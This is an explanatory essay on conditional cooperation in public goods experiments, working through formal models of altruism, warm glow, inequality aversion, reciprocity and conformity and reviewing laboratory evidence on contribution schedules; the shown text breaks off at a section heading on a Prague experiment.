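# Why People Give When Others Give: Altruism, Fairness and Conformity in Models of Human Cooperation

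## The public goods game and what each motive predicts

Conditional cooperation is the habit of giving to a common cause when others give and holding back when they don't. Economists study it mostly through a laboratory game about a shared pot of money, but it matters wherever a group depends on voluntary payment. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, mentions donations to the British lifeboat service, trade union subscriptions and the cost of the office Christmas party. These payments fund public goods, which benefit a whole group, including the members who did not pay. A free rider is someone who enjoys a public good without paying for it.

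A purely selfish person would always free ride, yet many people contribute. *Are people conditionally cooperative* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) classed half of its laboratory subjects as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and a third as free riders. Conditional cooperators may dislike ending up richer or poorer than the rest of the group, feel that they owe something to people who have been kind to them, or simply want to do what everyone else does. Some may have misunderstood the rules and taken the other players' contributions as a hint about the right answer. Altruism, in the sense of caring about other people's welfare, fits worst, although it seems the most obvious explanation. We can see why by writing each motive as a formula and working out what a person with that motive would do in one fixed game.

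### The game

The numbers that Fischbacher and colleagues used make a convenient running example. Four people play. Each starts with 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash, and each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. Every token in the pool therefore pays 0.4 tokens to each player, and a player who contributes g earns

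payoff = 20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return. If one player, Ann, puts in a token, she gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so she loses 0.6 no matter what the other three do. If money is all she cares about, giving nothing is always her best choice, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. But her token pays out 1.6 in total across the four players, more than the 1 it costs her, so the group earns most when everybody gives everything.

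If nobody gives, each player ends with 20 tokens. If all four give everything, each gets 32. If Ann keeps her 20 while the others give all of theirs, she gets 44 and they get 24 each. If she alone gives everything, she gets 8 and they get 28 each. The same conflict between individual and group interest exists in any group of n players as long as the marginal per capita return lies between 1/n and 1. Below 1/n, which is 0.25 with four players, a contribution would reduce the group's total payoff, and above 1 even a selfish player would contribute.

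Now suppose the experimenter asks Ann what she would give for every possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. Her answers make up her contribution schedule. Let m stand for the others' average. The pool then holds g + 3m tokens, and Ann's payoff simplifies to

payoff = 20 − 0.6g + 1.2m.

Ann gains 1.2 tokens for each token the others give on average, but their giving does not change what she loses by giving a token herself. So a selfish Ann writes zero on every line of the schedule. Her schedule can rise with m only if her utility function (U below), the formula by which she scores her options, includes something besides her own money.

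### Altruism and warm glow

A pure altruist values other people's payoffs for their own sake, whatever those people did. The simplest way to write this is with a constant weight w:

U = own payoff + w × (sum of the other three payoffs).

Contributing one more token costs Ann 0.6 and pays the other three players 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in total. She gains by giving it if 1.2w > 0.6, or w > 0.5. So she gives all 20 tokens if she values another player's token at more than half of her own, and nothing if she values it at less. This condition doesn't depend on the others' average contribution, so her schedule is flat either way.

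A constant weight is a crude assumption, since it makes the altruist care as much about the hundredth token in someone's pocket as about the first. Suppose instead that the value she places on the others' payoffs diminishes as they get richer. Call the sum of their payoffs S. They start with 60 tokens between them, pay in 3m, and collect 1.2 for every token in the pool, which works out to

S = 60 + 0.6m + 1.2g.

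Let Ann's utility be her own payoff plus 39 × ln(S), where the 39 has no significance beyond producing round numbers. Her next token is worth giving as long as 1.2 × 39/S exceeds 0.6, so she gives until S reaches 78 and then stops. Solving for g,

g = 15 − 0.5m.

The altruist gives less when the others give more, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. She gives 15 when they give nothing, but only 5 when they give everything, because they are then already well off.

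How steeply the altruist's giving falls as others give more depends on what she cares about. Croson, in *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, models the altruist as caring about the pool's earnings for the whole group, Ann included. If each unit of her own money is always worth the same to Ann, she has a target size for the pool and gives one token less for each token somebody else gives. With a target of 30 tokens, she gives 15 when the three others average 5, and nothing when they average 10. Economists call this crowding out. Croson notes that the evidence from charitable gifts and experiments shows little of the complete crowding out that pure altruism implies.

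The downward slope also requires that extra money not lose its value to Ann too quickly. If it did, she might pass some of it on when the others' giving made her richer. Croson takes the slope to be negative in general, which is slightly too strong for this game. But with only a few dollars at stake, the value anyone places on a dollar changes little, so the effect is safe to ignore.

Sugden concluded from the same logic that when many altruists support a public good, an increase in one person's gift leads the rest to cut theirs by almost as much. Assuming more altruism doesn't help, he argued, because to an altruist other people's welfare is another public good, which she would be happy for somebody else to pay for.

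A second kind of generous person cares about the act of giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that donors may respond to social pressure, guilt, sympathy or the wish for a "warm glow", and built a model in which the gift itself enters the donor's utility alongside the good it does. Take the warm glow alone and let it diminish with the size of the gift:

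U = own payoff + 6 × ln(1 + g).

Ann gives until the glow from one more token, 6/(1 + g), falls to the 0.6 that the token costs her. That happens at g = 9, for every value of m. If the glow did not diminish, she would give all or nothing. Andreoni's impurely altruistic donor has both motives, so her schedule lies between the flat line of warm glow and the falling line of altruism. She cuts her gift when others give more, but by less than a pure altruist would. This made the model attractive for explaining charity, where crowding out is partial. Theorists are still extending it, most recently Faias and Moreno-García (2025) in *On Donations*.

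Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, says that altruism and warm glow are both independent of how much other people cooperate. This is exactly true of warm glow and of altruism with a constant weight, but altruism with a diminishing weight predicts that people give less when others give more. He also describes a 1997 test by Palfrey and Prisbrey to distinguish altruism, warm glow and mistakes. They found no role for altruism in contributions, a warm glow in some people, and a good deal of error. Under ordinary assumptions, neither altruism nor warm glow leads people to give more because others do.

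### Inequality aversion

People who dislike unequal payoffs do give more. The standard formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. Their player compares her payoff with that of each other player in turn, and loses utility both when she is behind and when she is ahead. For four players:

U = own payoff − (α/3) × (total by which others are ahead of her) − (β/3) × (total by which she is ahead of others).

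Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β) and that β lies between 0 and 1. In a two-player game, someone with β = 0.5 who is richer than her partner is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to her partner. Someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink her advantage, which they regard as implausible. They see no such upper limit for α. A person with α = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other person 1.25 dollars poorer, and they think some people are like that.

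Suppose the other three all give m. If Ann gives a smaller amount g, she ends up m − g ahead of each of them. Giving one more token makes her 0.6 poorer and each of them 0.4 richer, so it closes the gap by one token, which is worth β to her. If β is above 0.6, she therefore keeps adding tokens until she reaches m. She stops there because another token would cost her 0.6 and also put her behind. If β is below 0.6, she gives nothing, whatever m is. Fehr and Schmidt prove that, in a group of any size, a player gives nothing if the marginal per capita return plus β is less than 1.

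A β above 0.6 is a strong assumption, because it means that a person who is ahead would rather hand over a dollar than keep it.

The derivation assumed that the others all give the same amount. If they instead give 0, 10 and 12, Ann's first token moves her closer to two people and puts her behind the third. Its value to her is (2/3)β − (1/3)α − 0.6, which can never be positive because α is at least as large as β. So she gives nothing. In this game an inequality-averse player matches the lowest contributor, and her schedule follows the average only if she imagines the others giving equal amounts or compares herself directly with the average.

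This makes cooperation fragile when all four players decide at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt show that nobody contributes in equilibrium if the number of players who would never give, divided by the group size minus one, exceeds half the marginal per capita return. Here that limit is 0.2, and a single such player makes the ratio one third, so one player with a low β stops the other three from contributing, however much they care about equality. If all four have a β above 0.6, any common contribution from 0 to 20 is an equilibrium. Inequality aversion therefore explains why people match each other's contributions, but not the level at which they match.

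Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people give little in some public goods experiments and a lot in others. In the experiments they collected, people repeated the game for several rounds, and 73 percent of the 1,042 subjects gave nothing in the last round. Yet in an experiment by Fehr and Gächter with the same group size of four and the same return of 0.4, about 80 percent gave everything in the last round once they could pay to punish one another. A group of only selfish players would behave the same way in both versions. A group with some inequality-averse people would not, because those people dislike being behind a free rider enough to spend money on reducing his payoff, and the selfish players contribute because they expect this. It is a real achievement for one small formula to account for both results, but it has too few parameters and allows too many equilibria to predict individual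 choices.

### Reciprocity

Inequality aversion concerns only outcomes. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences does not care whether Ben, one of the other three, gave 10 tokens out of goodwill or a machine took them from him. Reciprocity also concerns intentions, because people respond to kindness with kindness and to unkindness with unkindness. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) defines it as a response to perceived kindness, which depends on both how fair the resulting division is and what the other person intended.

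In the running game, a contribution can plausibly be seen as kind, because each token Ben puts in makes him 0.6 poorer and Ann 0.4 richer. The higher the others' average, the kinder they seem and the more a reciprocal Ann wants to give back, so her schedule rises with m. How steeply it rises depends on how she interprets their motives and how strongly she responds, and neither can be found by a simple calculation.

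That is one reason why Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out. Rabin's 1993 model includes them, but it covers only two-person games and relies on a version of game theory in which players' payoffs depend on their beliefs about each other. Fehr and Schmidt accepted the omission as a limitation of their model because they wanted to analyse groups and markets.

Sugden means something different by reciprocity. He starts from a moral rule he calls unconditional commitment, which requires you to make the contribution that you would most like everyone to make. If all four players give the same amount g, each earns 20 + 0.6g, so Ann would most like everyone to give 20, and the rule obliges her to give 20 whatever the others do. Sugden thought few people would accept this rule, because it can require you to help a group whose other members refuse to help you. He proposed a weaker principle, that you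 must not free ride on people who are contributing. Roughly, if everyone else in a group gives at least a certain amount, and you would want the whole group to give at least that much, then you must give at least that much too.

Croson condenses Sugden's principle into matching the lowest contributor, up to the commitment level. This omits Sugden's provision that any set of people can count as a group, so one refuser does not release Ann from her obligation to the others. Suppose the others give 0, 10 and 12. Ann and the two contributors form a group of three, in which a token from each member returns 1.2 tokens to each, so Ann would like all three to give as much as they can. She therefore owes them at least 10. She owes nothing more to the person who gave 12, because a token from each of the two returns only 0.8 to each. So in the running game, Sugden's principle obliges her to match the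 middle of the three other contributions, whereas inequality aversion predicts that she gives nothing. Croson's own subjects tracked the median rather than the minimum.

Her study distinguishes the theories only by the sign of the relation they imply between a person's giving and that person's beliefs about what others will give. Self-interest and commitment imply no relation, altruism a negative one, and reciprocity a positive one. She found a positive relation and concluded in favour of reciprocity. This is strong evidence against altruism and commitment but weaker evidence for reciprocity, because inequality aversion and conformity also make giving rise with the giving of others.

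### Conformity

To conform is to move one's behaviour toward what others do or approve of, apart from any effect on payoffs. What Ann moves toward is a perceived norm. It may be descriptive (what she believes the others do) or normative (what she believes one ought to do). In the simplest formula, departing from the norm carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance:

U = own payoff − (k/2) × (g − m)²

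Here m is the norm, for now the others' average, and k measures how much Ann minds departing from it. If she is below the norm, one more token reduces the penalty by k(m − g) and costs 0.6. She stops where the two are equal:

g = m − 0.6/k.

With k = 0.2 she gives m − 3, so she gives 7 when the others average 10, 17 when they average 20, and nothing when they average 3 or less. A stronger conformist stays closer to the others' average, and with k = 0.6 the gap is one token. For a weak conformist, with k at 0.03 or lower, the gap is 20 tokens or more, so her schedule is zero on every line and a reader would classify her as a free rider.

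Most people who follow others do so less than one for one, and a small change to the norm reproduces that. Suppose Ann thinks 10 tokens is the decent amount, and that her norm lies halfway between this personal standard and the others' average. The norm is then 5 + 0.5 × average, and with k = 0.2,

g = 2 + 0.5 × average.

She gives 2 when the others give nothing and 12 when they give everything.

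The table collects the schedules worked out so far, for cases in which the other three all give the same amount.

| Motive | Others give 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruism, constant weight above 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Altruism, diminishing value | 15 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Warm glow | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Inequality aversion, β above 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
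| Conformity, k = 0.2, norm = others' average | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Conformity, k = 0.2, norm halfway to 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 12 |

The quadratic penalty is a convenient shorthand, and economists disagree about what motive it represents. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) uses a concern for status instead of a penalty for distance. A person's status depends on what others infer about their character from their actions. If status matters enough, many people with different tastes follow one rigid standard of behaviour, because departing from it would make a bad impression. If it matters little, no conformity appears. On this account, a laboratory game with anonymous players should show little conformity, because nobody can trace a choice to the player who made it. Other theorists hold that social influence changes people's tastes, which could happen without any audience. *Understanding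 conformity* (Bernheim and Exley) sets out to test accounts based on beliefs against accounts based on changing preferences.

A person can also follow others without wanting to resemble them. *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings* (Clark and Oswald, 1998) models people who enjoy surpassing others. Whether they imitate others depends on how that enjoyment changes as their lead grows. If each further step ahead brings less pleasure than the one before, a rise in other people's actions makes catching up more valuable, so they follow. If each step brings more pleasure, they do less when others do more. If the pleasure is proportional to the lead, other people's actions don't affect theirs.

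Their result also holds in the running game. Suppose Ann likes to be a little more generous than the others, and gets d − 0.1d² in utility from giving d tokens more than their average. Her enjoyment grows until she leads by five tokens. She gives more until the utility of one more token, 1 − 0.2d, equals its cost of 0.6. This happens at d = 2, so she gives m + 2. The earlier Ann wanted to fit in and this one wants to stand out, but both schedules rise one for one and differ only in height. Clark and Oswald show that the slope is one because the private cost of each further token is constant. If that cost rose with the amount given, Ann would follow the others less than one for one, even without a personal standard.

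### Why fairness and conformity give the same formula

The conformity formula contains Ann's distance from the others' average contribution, and a fairness formula contains her distance from their average payoff. In the running game these are the same number. Compare Ann with Ben:

Ann's payoff = 20 − (Ann's contribution) + 0.4 × pool

Ben's payoff = 20 − (Ben's contribution) + 0.4 × pool

Subtract one from the other. The 20s cancel, and so does the pool, since both players draw the same amount from it. What remains is

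Ann's payoff − Ben's payoff = Ben's contribution − Ann's contribution.

The same holds for each of the other players, so it holds for their average. Ann's payoff lead over the others equals their average contribution minus her own, or m − g. Now give her a quadratic dislike of unequal payoffs, with strength f:

U = own payoff − (f/2) × (payoff lead)² = own payoff − (f/2) × (m − g)²

This is the conformity formula with f in place of k. Ann fills in the same schedule whether she cares only about equal payoffs or only about doing what others do. If she cares about both, the penalties add up to ((f + k)/2) × (g − m)², and we can infer only the sum f + k from her choices, so a total of 0.2 could be all fairness, all conformity, or any mixture.

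The argument doesn't depend on the 20, the 0.4 or the number of players. It doesn't depend on the square either, because any function of the payoff gap is also a function of the contribution gap. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can be read as describing a conformist who minds giving less than each of the others at a rate of β and giving more at a rate of α. So a researcher cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different function of the payoff gap.

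The personal standard does not help either. Suppose Ann has a quadratic attachment to giving 10 and a quadratic dislike of unequal payoffs, each of strength 0.1. Adding the two penalties and completing the square gives a single penalty of strength 0.2 around the point halfway between 10 and the others' average, plus a term that does not depend on her contribution. She too gives 2 + 0.5 × average, even though she does not care what is normal.

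The difference between conformity and fairness matters outside the laboratory. A charity can influence a conformist by publishing the average gift of almost any group she looks to for guidance, but a donor who cares about equal payoffs will want to know how well off the people in that group are.

### What breaks the tie

The cancellation needed two things: equal endowments and equal draws from the pool. Remove either and fairness and conformity come apart.

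If Ann has 30 tokens and the others have 20 each, and each of them gives 8, her payoff lead is 10 + m − g, where m is the others' average contribution and g is hers. With a fairness penalty of strength 0.2, she gives 15 tokens, which reduces her lead to 3. A conformist of the same strength still gives m − 3, or 5. Sugden raised a complication when he asked how to measure people's efforts. If the norm is a share of income, as with a tithe, the others are giving 40 percent, so Ann's norm is 12 tokens and conformity leads her to give 9. An experiment with unequal endowments separates the two motives cleanly only if the experimenter knows whether people have tokens or percentages in mind.

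Unequal returns avoid that trouble. If everyone still has 20 tokens but Ann earns 0.6 from each token in the pool while the others earn 0.4, giving costs her only 0.4 per token. A conformist with k = 0.2 then gives m − 2, which is 6 when the others give 8. But Ann also earns more from the pool than the others do, and this advantage grows with the pool. She ends up 1.6m − 0.8g ahead of them. Because she has to give far more than they do to stay level, a fairness penalty of strength 0.2 leads her to give 2m − 3.1, or almost 13 tokens when the others give 8.

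This works only if players know that the returns differ. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) point to an earlier experiment in which subjects were told that returns might differ but not whether they did. Those subjects could not work out who was earning more, so their choices are poor evidence of whether they minded unequal earnings.

Punishment also separates the motives. Suppose that after everyone has contributed, Ann can pay c tokens to take one token away from a free rider, and that the other two players gave as much as she did. Paying costs her c, narrows her gap to the free rider by 1 − c, and leaves her c behind each of the other two. With Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, she gains from this if c is below α/(3 + 3α), which is about 0.27 for α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt conservatively estimate, from the offers that people reject in bargaining experiments, that 10 percent of people have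 an α of 4. A conformist whose penalty depends on contributions gains nothing by punishing, because contributions are already fixed. To make her punish, one would have to add to the model a separate wish to see others obey the norm.

The last way to break the tie is to keep the game symmetric and change who decides. A computer draws the other three contributions at random, Ann is told this, and all four players are paid as usual. If the computer draws high numbers, Ann still ends up ahead of three real people by m − g, so an inequality-averse Ann fills in the same schedule as before. A conformist Ann has nothing to follow, because the numbers no longer show what anybody does or thinks is right, and a reciprocal Ann has no reason to give in return, because nobody chose to be generous. In 2018, experimenters in Prague used this method with 192 students to measure the motives separately.

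## The experiments that established conditional cooperation

The Prague experimenters adapted a method that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had introduced in Zurich in 2001. Until then, economists had mostly inferred conditional cooperation from patterns in what people gave. If Ann gives more after Ben has given more, she may be returning his generosity, but she may also be selfish and want to keep him giving. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore used a game that people played only once, and recorded how much each person would give for every average amount the others might give. Any of these answers could affect the players' earnings.

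### The contribution table

Their subjects were 44 first-year university students, none of them studying economics, who played the game described above in groups of four. Before starting, they all correctly answered ten questions about how the payoffs work.

Each student then made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The first was the unconditional contribution, a single amount between 0 and 20. The second was a contribution schedule, a table with 21 lines in which the student entered a contribution for each average from 0 to 20, rounded to a whole number. This is a version of the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten devised in 1967. The experimenter collects a person's response to every situation that could arise, then carries out the response to the situation that occurs.

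Each of the 22 answers had to be able to affect a participant's earnings, so when everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die. In each group, the member with that number contributed according to the table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. Suppose the four members chose unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens and the die picks the fourth. The other three average 6, so her contribution is the entry in line 6 of her table instead of 10. If she entered 5 there, the pool holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens and she earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2.

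Any line of the contribution table could determine the payoffs, and each token contributed on that line costs the student 0.6 of a token, so a student who wants only money should enter 21 zeros. She also can't influence the others, since they have already chosen and the game ends there. The unconditional contribution is harder to interpret because, as Fischbacher and colleagues point out, even a selfish player might give something if he expects the fourth player to respond to it. But this incentive is weak. One extra token raises the average contribution of the three by a third of a token, and if the fourth player matches that increase exactly, the first player gains 0.13 of a token from the match after losing 0.6 on his own contribution.

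Half the students, 22 of them, were conditional cooperators. Schedules with small dips also counted as conditional cooperation, provided that a rank correlation, which measures whether two lists of numbers rise together, was positive and significant at the 1 percent level. Thirteen students entered only zeros. Six had hump-shaped schedules, in which they roughly matched the others up to an average of about 10 tokens and then gave less and less. Of the remaining three, one gave a single token on every line and two had no recognisable pattern.

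Only four students matched the others exactly on every line. Only 11.9 percent of conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to, so the typical conditional cooperator gives somewhat less than the others. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias.

The students filled in a hypothetical table again at the end, with almost identical results. This is weak evidence of stable preferences, since they could have remembered their earlier answers. The sample was also only 44 people, so a measured share of 50 percent is compatible with a true share of 35 or 65 percent.

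### Replications and refined types

Many laboratories have since repeated the experiment, and they did not all sort schedules in the same way. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and applied one set of rules to all of them:

- A free rider enters zero on every line.
- An unconditional cooperator enters the same positive amount on every line.
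- A conditional cooperator's schedule rises and never falls, or has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the others' average.
- A triangle cooperator's schedule rises to a peak and then falls, or has a correlation of at least 0.5 before the peak and −0.5 or lower after it.
- Everyone else is "other".

Some schedules fit two of these descriptions. Suppose Ann matches the others' average contribution up to 15 tokens, then gives one token less for each additional token they give, ending at 10. Her schedule has a peak, but its correlation with the others' average is almost 0.9. Thöni and Volk classify such a person as a conditional cooperator if the last entry is above the average of the whole schedule. Ann's last entry is 10 and her average is 8.6, so she counts as one.

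Under these rules, 61.3 percent of people are conditional cooperators, 19.2 percent are free riders and 10.4 percent are triangle cooperators, according to the summary in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026). Very few people give a constant positive amount.

The share of conditional cooperators varies a good deal across newer samples. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games*, tested 232 Americans online and found far more conditional cooperators than the original work did. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* reports shares close to the original ones but does not count hump-shaped schedules separately.

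| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Thöni and Volk, pooled | over 7,000 | 61.3% | 19.2% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 | 79.3% | 13.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| *The signaling role of feedback* | 96 | 53.1% | 20.8% | in "other" | 26.0% |

Most of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, count 16 of the 18 studies in Thöni and Volk's analysis as Western; the other two covered Japan and Russia. After adding studies from Ethiopia, Vietnam and Colombia, they estimate the average share of conditional cooperators at 59 percent in Western samples and 51 percent elsewhere. The difference is not statistically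 significant, but a difference of this size was unlikely to reach significance with only five non-Western samples.

Their own experiment is better evidence because they ran the same design in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Schedules were similar in all four countries, but people in Morocco and Turkey gave less, mainly because they expected others to give less.

Eichenseer and Moser also asked whether the types carry over to another game. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player decides whether to send money to the other, and the second player states in advance how to respond to each choice. Of the 134 people who would send only if the other had sent, 125 were conditional cooperators in the contribution table too. But of the 78 who would always keep their money in the simpler game, only 27 entered all zeros in the table, and 44 entered amounts that rose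 with others' contributions. The table may bring out cooperation that the simpler game does not, but Eichenseer and Moser suspect that it overstates cooperation, because it is harder to understand.

Researchers can also classify people by how they respond to one another in repeated play. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) classifies players in 134 Honduran villages this way and finds 48.4 percent conditional cooperators, 8.5 percent free riders, 3.1 percent triangle cooperators and 40 percent others. These shares are not directly comparable with those in the table because each villager responded only to the contributions other players actually made.

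### Why giving declines

When people play the public goods game repeatedly, they usually give a substantial amount at first and then less as the rounds go on. In 1988, Andreoni restarted the game after such a decline, and giving recovered. This suggests that people were not simply learning that free riding earns them more.

Fischbacher and colleagues suggested another explanation for the decline in giving, in which nobody's preferences change. Suppose a group has one free rider and three players who each give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If the three matchers start by giving 10, each gives 6.7 in the second round, because the others gave 10, 10 and nothing. They then give 4.4, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.3. By the tenth round they give only 0.3, so someone who saw only that round would think all four players were selfish.

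Giving can also decline without a free rider if everybody wants to give a little less than the others, or it could decline because people become more pessimistic about one another for reasons unrelated to what they see. To find out which of these matters, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured schedules, beliefs and actual contributions in the same 140 people in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*.

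Every subject filled in the contribution table and played ten rounds of the ordinary game. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after each round to discourage players from building reputations. In each round, players stated how much they expected the other three to give on average, with a small bonus for accuracy, and afterwards learned what the group had given. About half the subjects filled in the table first, and the rest played the ten rounds first. The order made no detectable difference to how people filled in the table, even though those who played first had seen cooperation fall. Under the 2001 classification rules, 55 percent were conditional cooperators, 23 percent free riders and 12 percent triangle cooperators.

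Giving and beliefs fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that people formed their beliefs like this:

belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × (what the others gave last round) + 0.569 × (own belief last round)

People adjust their expectations about two fifths of the way toward what they have just seen, so someone who expected 10 and saw the others give 6 would expect 8.3 next time. The formula barely lowers expectations that match what the others give. Someone who expects 8 and sees the others give 8 would next expect 7.99.

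Contributions depended both on what people had written in their tables and directly on their beliefs:

contribution = 0.242 × (the table's entry for that belief) + 0.666 × belief − 0.473

If Ann expects 10 and her table has 6 on that line, the formula puts her contribution at 7.6. People were therefore more cooperative in live play than in their tables. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to keep everyone's expectations high, even though they would soon be in a different group. When they left out the 10 percent of subjects they could not classify, the weight on the table rose to 0.443, and in the last five rounds it reached 0.614.

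They used these estimates to simulate the ten rounds, starting each simulated player from a real subject's first-round contribution and belief. They varied how players contribute and how they form beliefs. Players with "naive" beliefs expect the others to repeat their contributions from the previous round.

| How players contribute | Naive beliefs | Estimated beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They match their belief exactly | Stays at about 8 tokens | Stays at about 8 tokens |
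| They follow their own schedules | Falls faster than in the experiment | Close to the experiment |
| They all follow the average schedule | Falls too fast, then levels off | Second-best fit, then levels off |

The first row is the most important because it shows that cooperation would not decline if people matched what they expected others to give, even if they formed beliefs the way real people do. Beliefs fall because contributions fall. In the best simulation, a one-token difference in predicted giving went with a difference of 1.002 tokens in actual giving. This fit is weaker evidence than it appears, since Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the weights in their formulas from the same ten rounds they then simulated. But the schedules came from a separate task, and the simulation would show no decline if people in those schedules did not give less than others.

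Fischbacher and Gächter draw a further conclusion that their evidence supports less well. Because the two lower rows of the table gave similar results, they argue that differences between people hardly matter, and that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway. The average schedule in the last row, 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average, covers everybody, including the free riders. If everyone other than the conditional cooperators had a flat schedule, the conditional cooperators would need a slope of about 0.77 to produce the average slope of 0.425.

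For example, the group with one free rider and three exact matchers has an average schedule with a slope of 0.75. If four identical people followed that schedule, starting at the group's average of 7.5, their contributions would fall to 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2, even though none of them is a free rider. The actual group's average falls from 7.5 to 5.0, 3.3 and 2.2, and it would not fall at all without the free rider. Replacing individuals with their average does not remove the free rider's effect, because the free rider's flat schedule lowers the slope of the schedule that everyone is then assumed to follow.

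If free riders cause the decline, a group could sustain cooperation by excluding them, but if most people want to give slightly less than others, excluding anyone would only delay the decline. One reanalysis, which sorted pooled schedules by similarity, suggests that the free-rider explanation is closer to the truth. According to the summary by Hausladen and colleagues, 38.8 percent of people match others' contributions approximately one for one and 18.9 percent respond more weakly. So the shortfall that Fischbacher and Gächter emphasise may occur in only a minority of conditional cooperators.

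A fixed schedule may also not describe everyone in repeated play. Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and found that 21.4 percent of them often switched between cooperating and holding back. They call these people switchers, and argue that tolerating a brief defection can prevent a needless breakdown in cooperation. Their model assumes that people move between distinct cooperative and uncooperative intentions, so the result depends partly on that assumption.

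### The hump

Hump-shaped schedules appear in about a tenth of people across samples, and researchers have often dismissed them as noise. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, argue that such a strategy can benefit those who use it. In many real tasks, such as a hunt, a group needs a certain amount of effort and gains little from more. Someone who helps when others are helping a little, and eases off when they are doing plenty, shares in the catch without wasting effort.

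One study simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Players were conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators, free riders or hump-shaped contributors. In groups of four, with a fairly steep threshold, conditional cooperators came to make up about 96 percent of players. In groups of twelve, hump-shaped contributors made up about 56 percent and free riders did not take over. Without the hump-shaped strategy, free riders prevailed at the same threshold in groups of nine or more.

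A group of only hump-shaped contributors stays just below the threshold, and one unconditional cooperator pushes it over. That person gains more from the group's success than the contribution costs, so each type helps the other persist.

This account is clever, but it doesn't fit the laboratory results well. The groups in the Zurich experiment had four members and no threshold, so people would have to be applying a habit from larger groups elsewhere. And in the simulations, where the strategy is most common, unconditional cooperators make up 10 to 25 percent of the population, but Thöni and Volk found hardly any such people.

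### What the schedules rule out

Of the motives set out earlier, warm glow and altruism with a constant weight explain the results worst. They predict that anyone who gives at all will give the same amount whatever others give, but only one of the 44 Zurich students gave a fixed amount above zero. Altruism with a diminishing weight does not explain most people's choices either, since Fischbacher and Gächter found only a few people who gave less as others gave more. These motives could still raise the amounts that conditional cooperators give.

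The free riders may be selfish, but a weak altruist, a weak conformist or someone who only mildly dislikes being ahead would also contribute nothing, whatever the others gave.

Inequality aversion, reciprocity and conformity all remain possible explanations, as does misunderstanding of the game. The partial matching counts against inequality aversion, though not decisively. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, players match exactly or give nothing when the others all give the same amount, and few people matched exactly. But the table shows only the others' average contribution. If Ann is inequality-averse and imagines that an average of 10 stands for contributions of 7, 10 and 13, she gives 7. Her apparent self-serving bias could be a refusal to end up poorer than the least generous member of the group.

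Conformity can produce partial matching too, though not every formula for it will do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation*, assume that people treat the others' average as the proper contribution and lose utility by falling short of it:

U = a × ln(own payoff) − b × ln(c + shortfall)

Here a is the weight on money, b the weight on the norm, and c a constant. They derive a rising schedule with a slope below one whenever a is greater than b, and use it to measure how much each subject respects the norm. The derivation finds the point where utility stops changing, but for these subjects that point is the worst choice available. With a = 3, b = 1, c = 10 and others who average 10, the solution is to give 3.3 tokens, for a utility of 7.39. Giving nothing yields 7.40 and giving 10 yields 7.47. With the logarithm, the first token of shortfall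 lowers utility the most, so someone who falls short at all may as well give nothing. With the quadratic penalty used earlier, small departures from the norm barely lower utility, and the model does produce people who give more when others do, but less than the others give.

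## The Prague experiment that separates fairness, reciprocity and conformity

In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2023) had each student fill in the contribution table four times to find out how much of conditional cooperation comes from each motive. The game stayed the same, and only the origin of the numbers in the table changed. If a student answers the same way whether her groupmates chose their own contributions or a computer chose for them, she can't be responding to their intentions.

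### Four versions of the table

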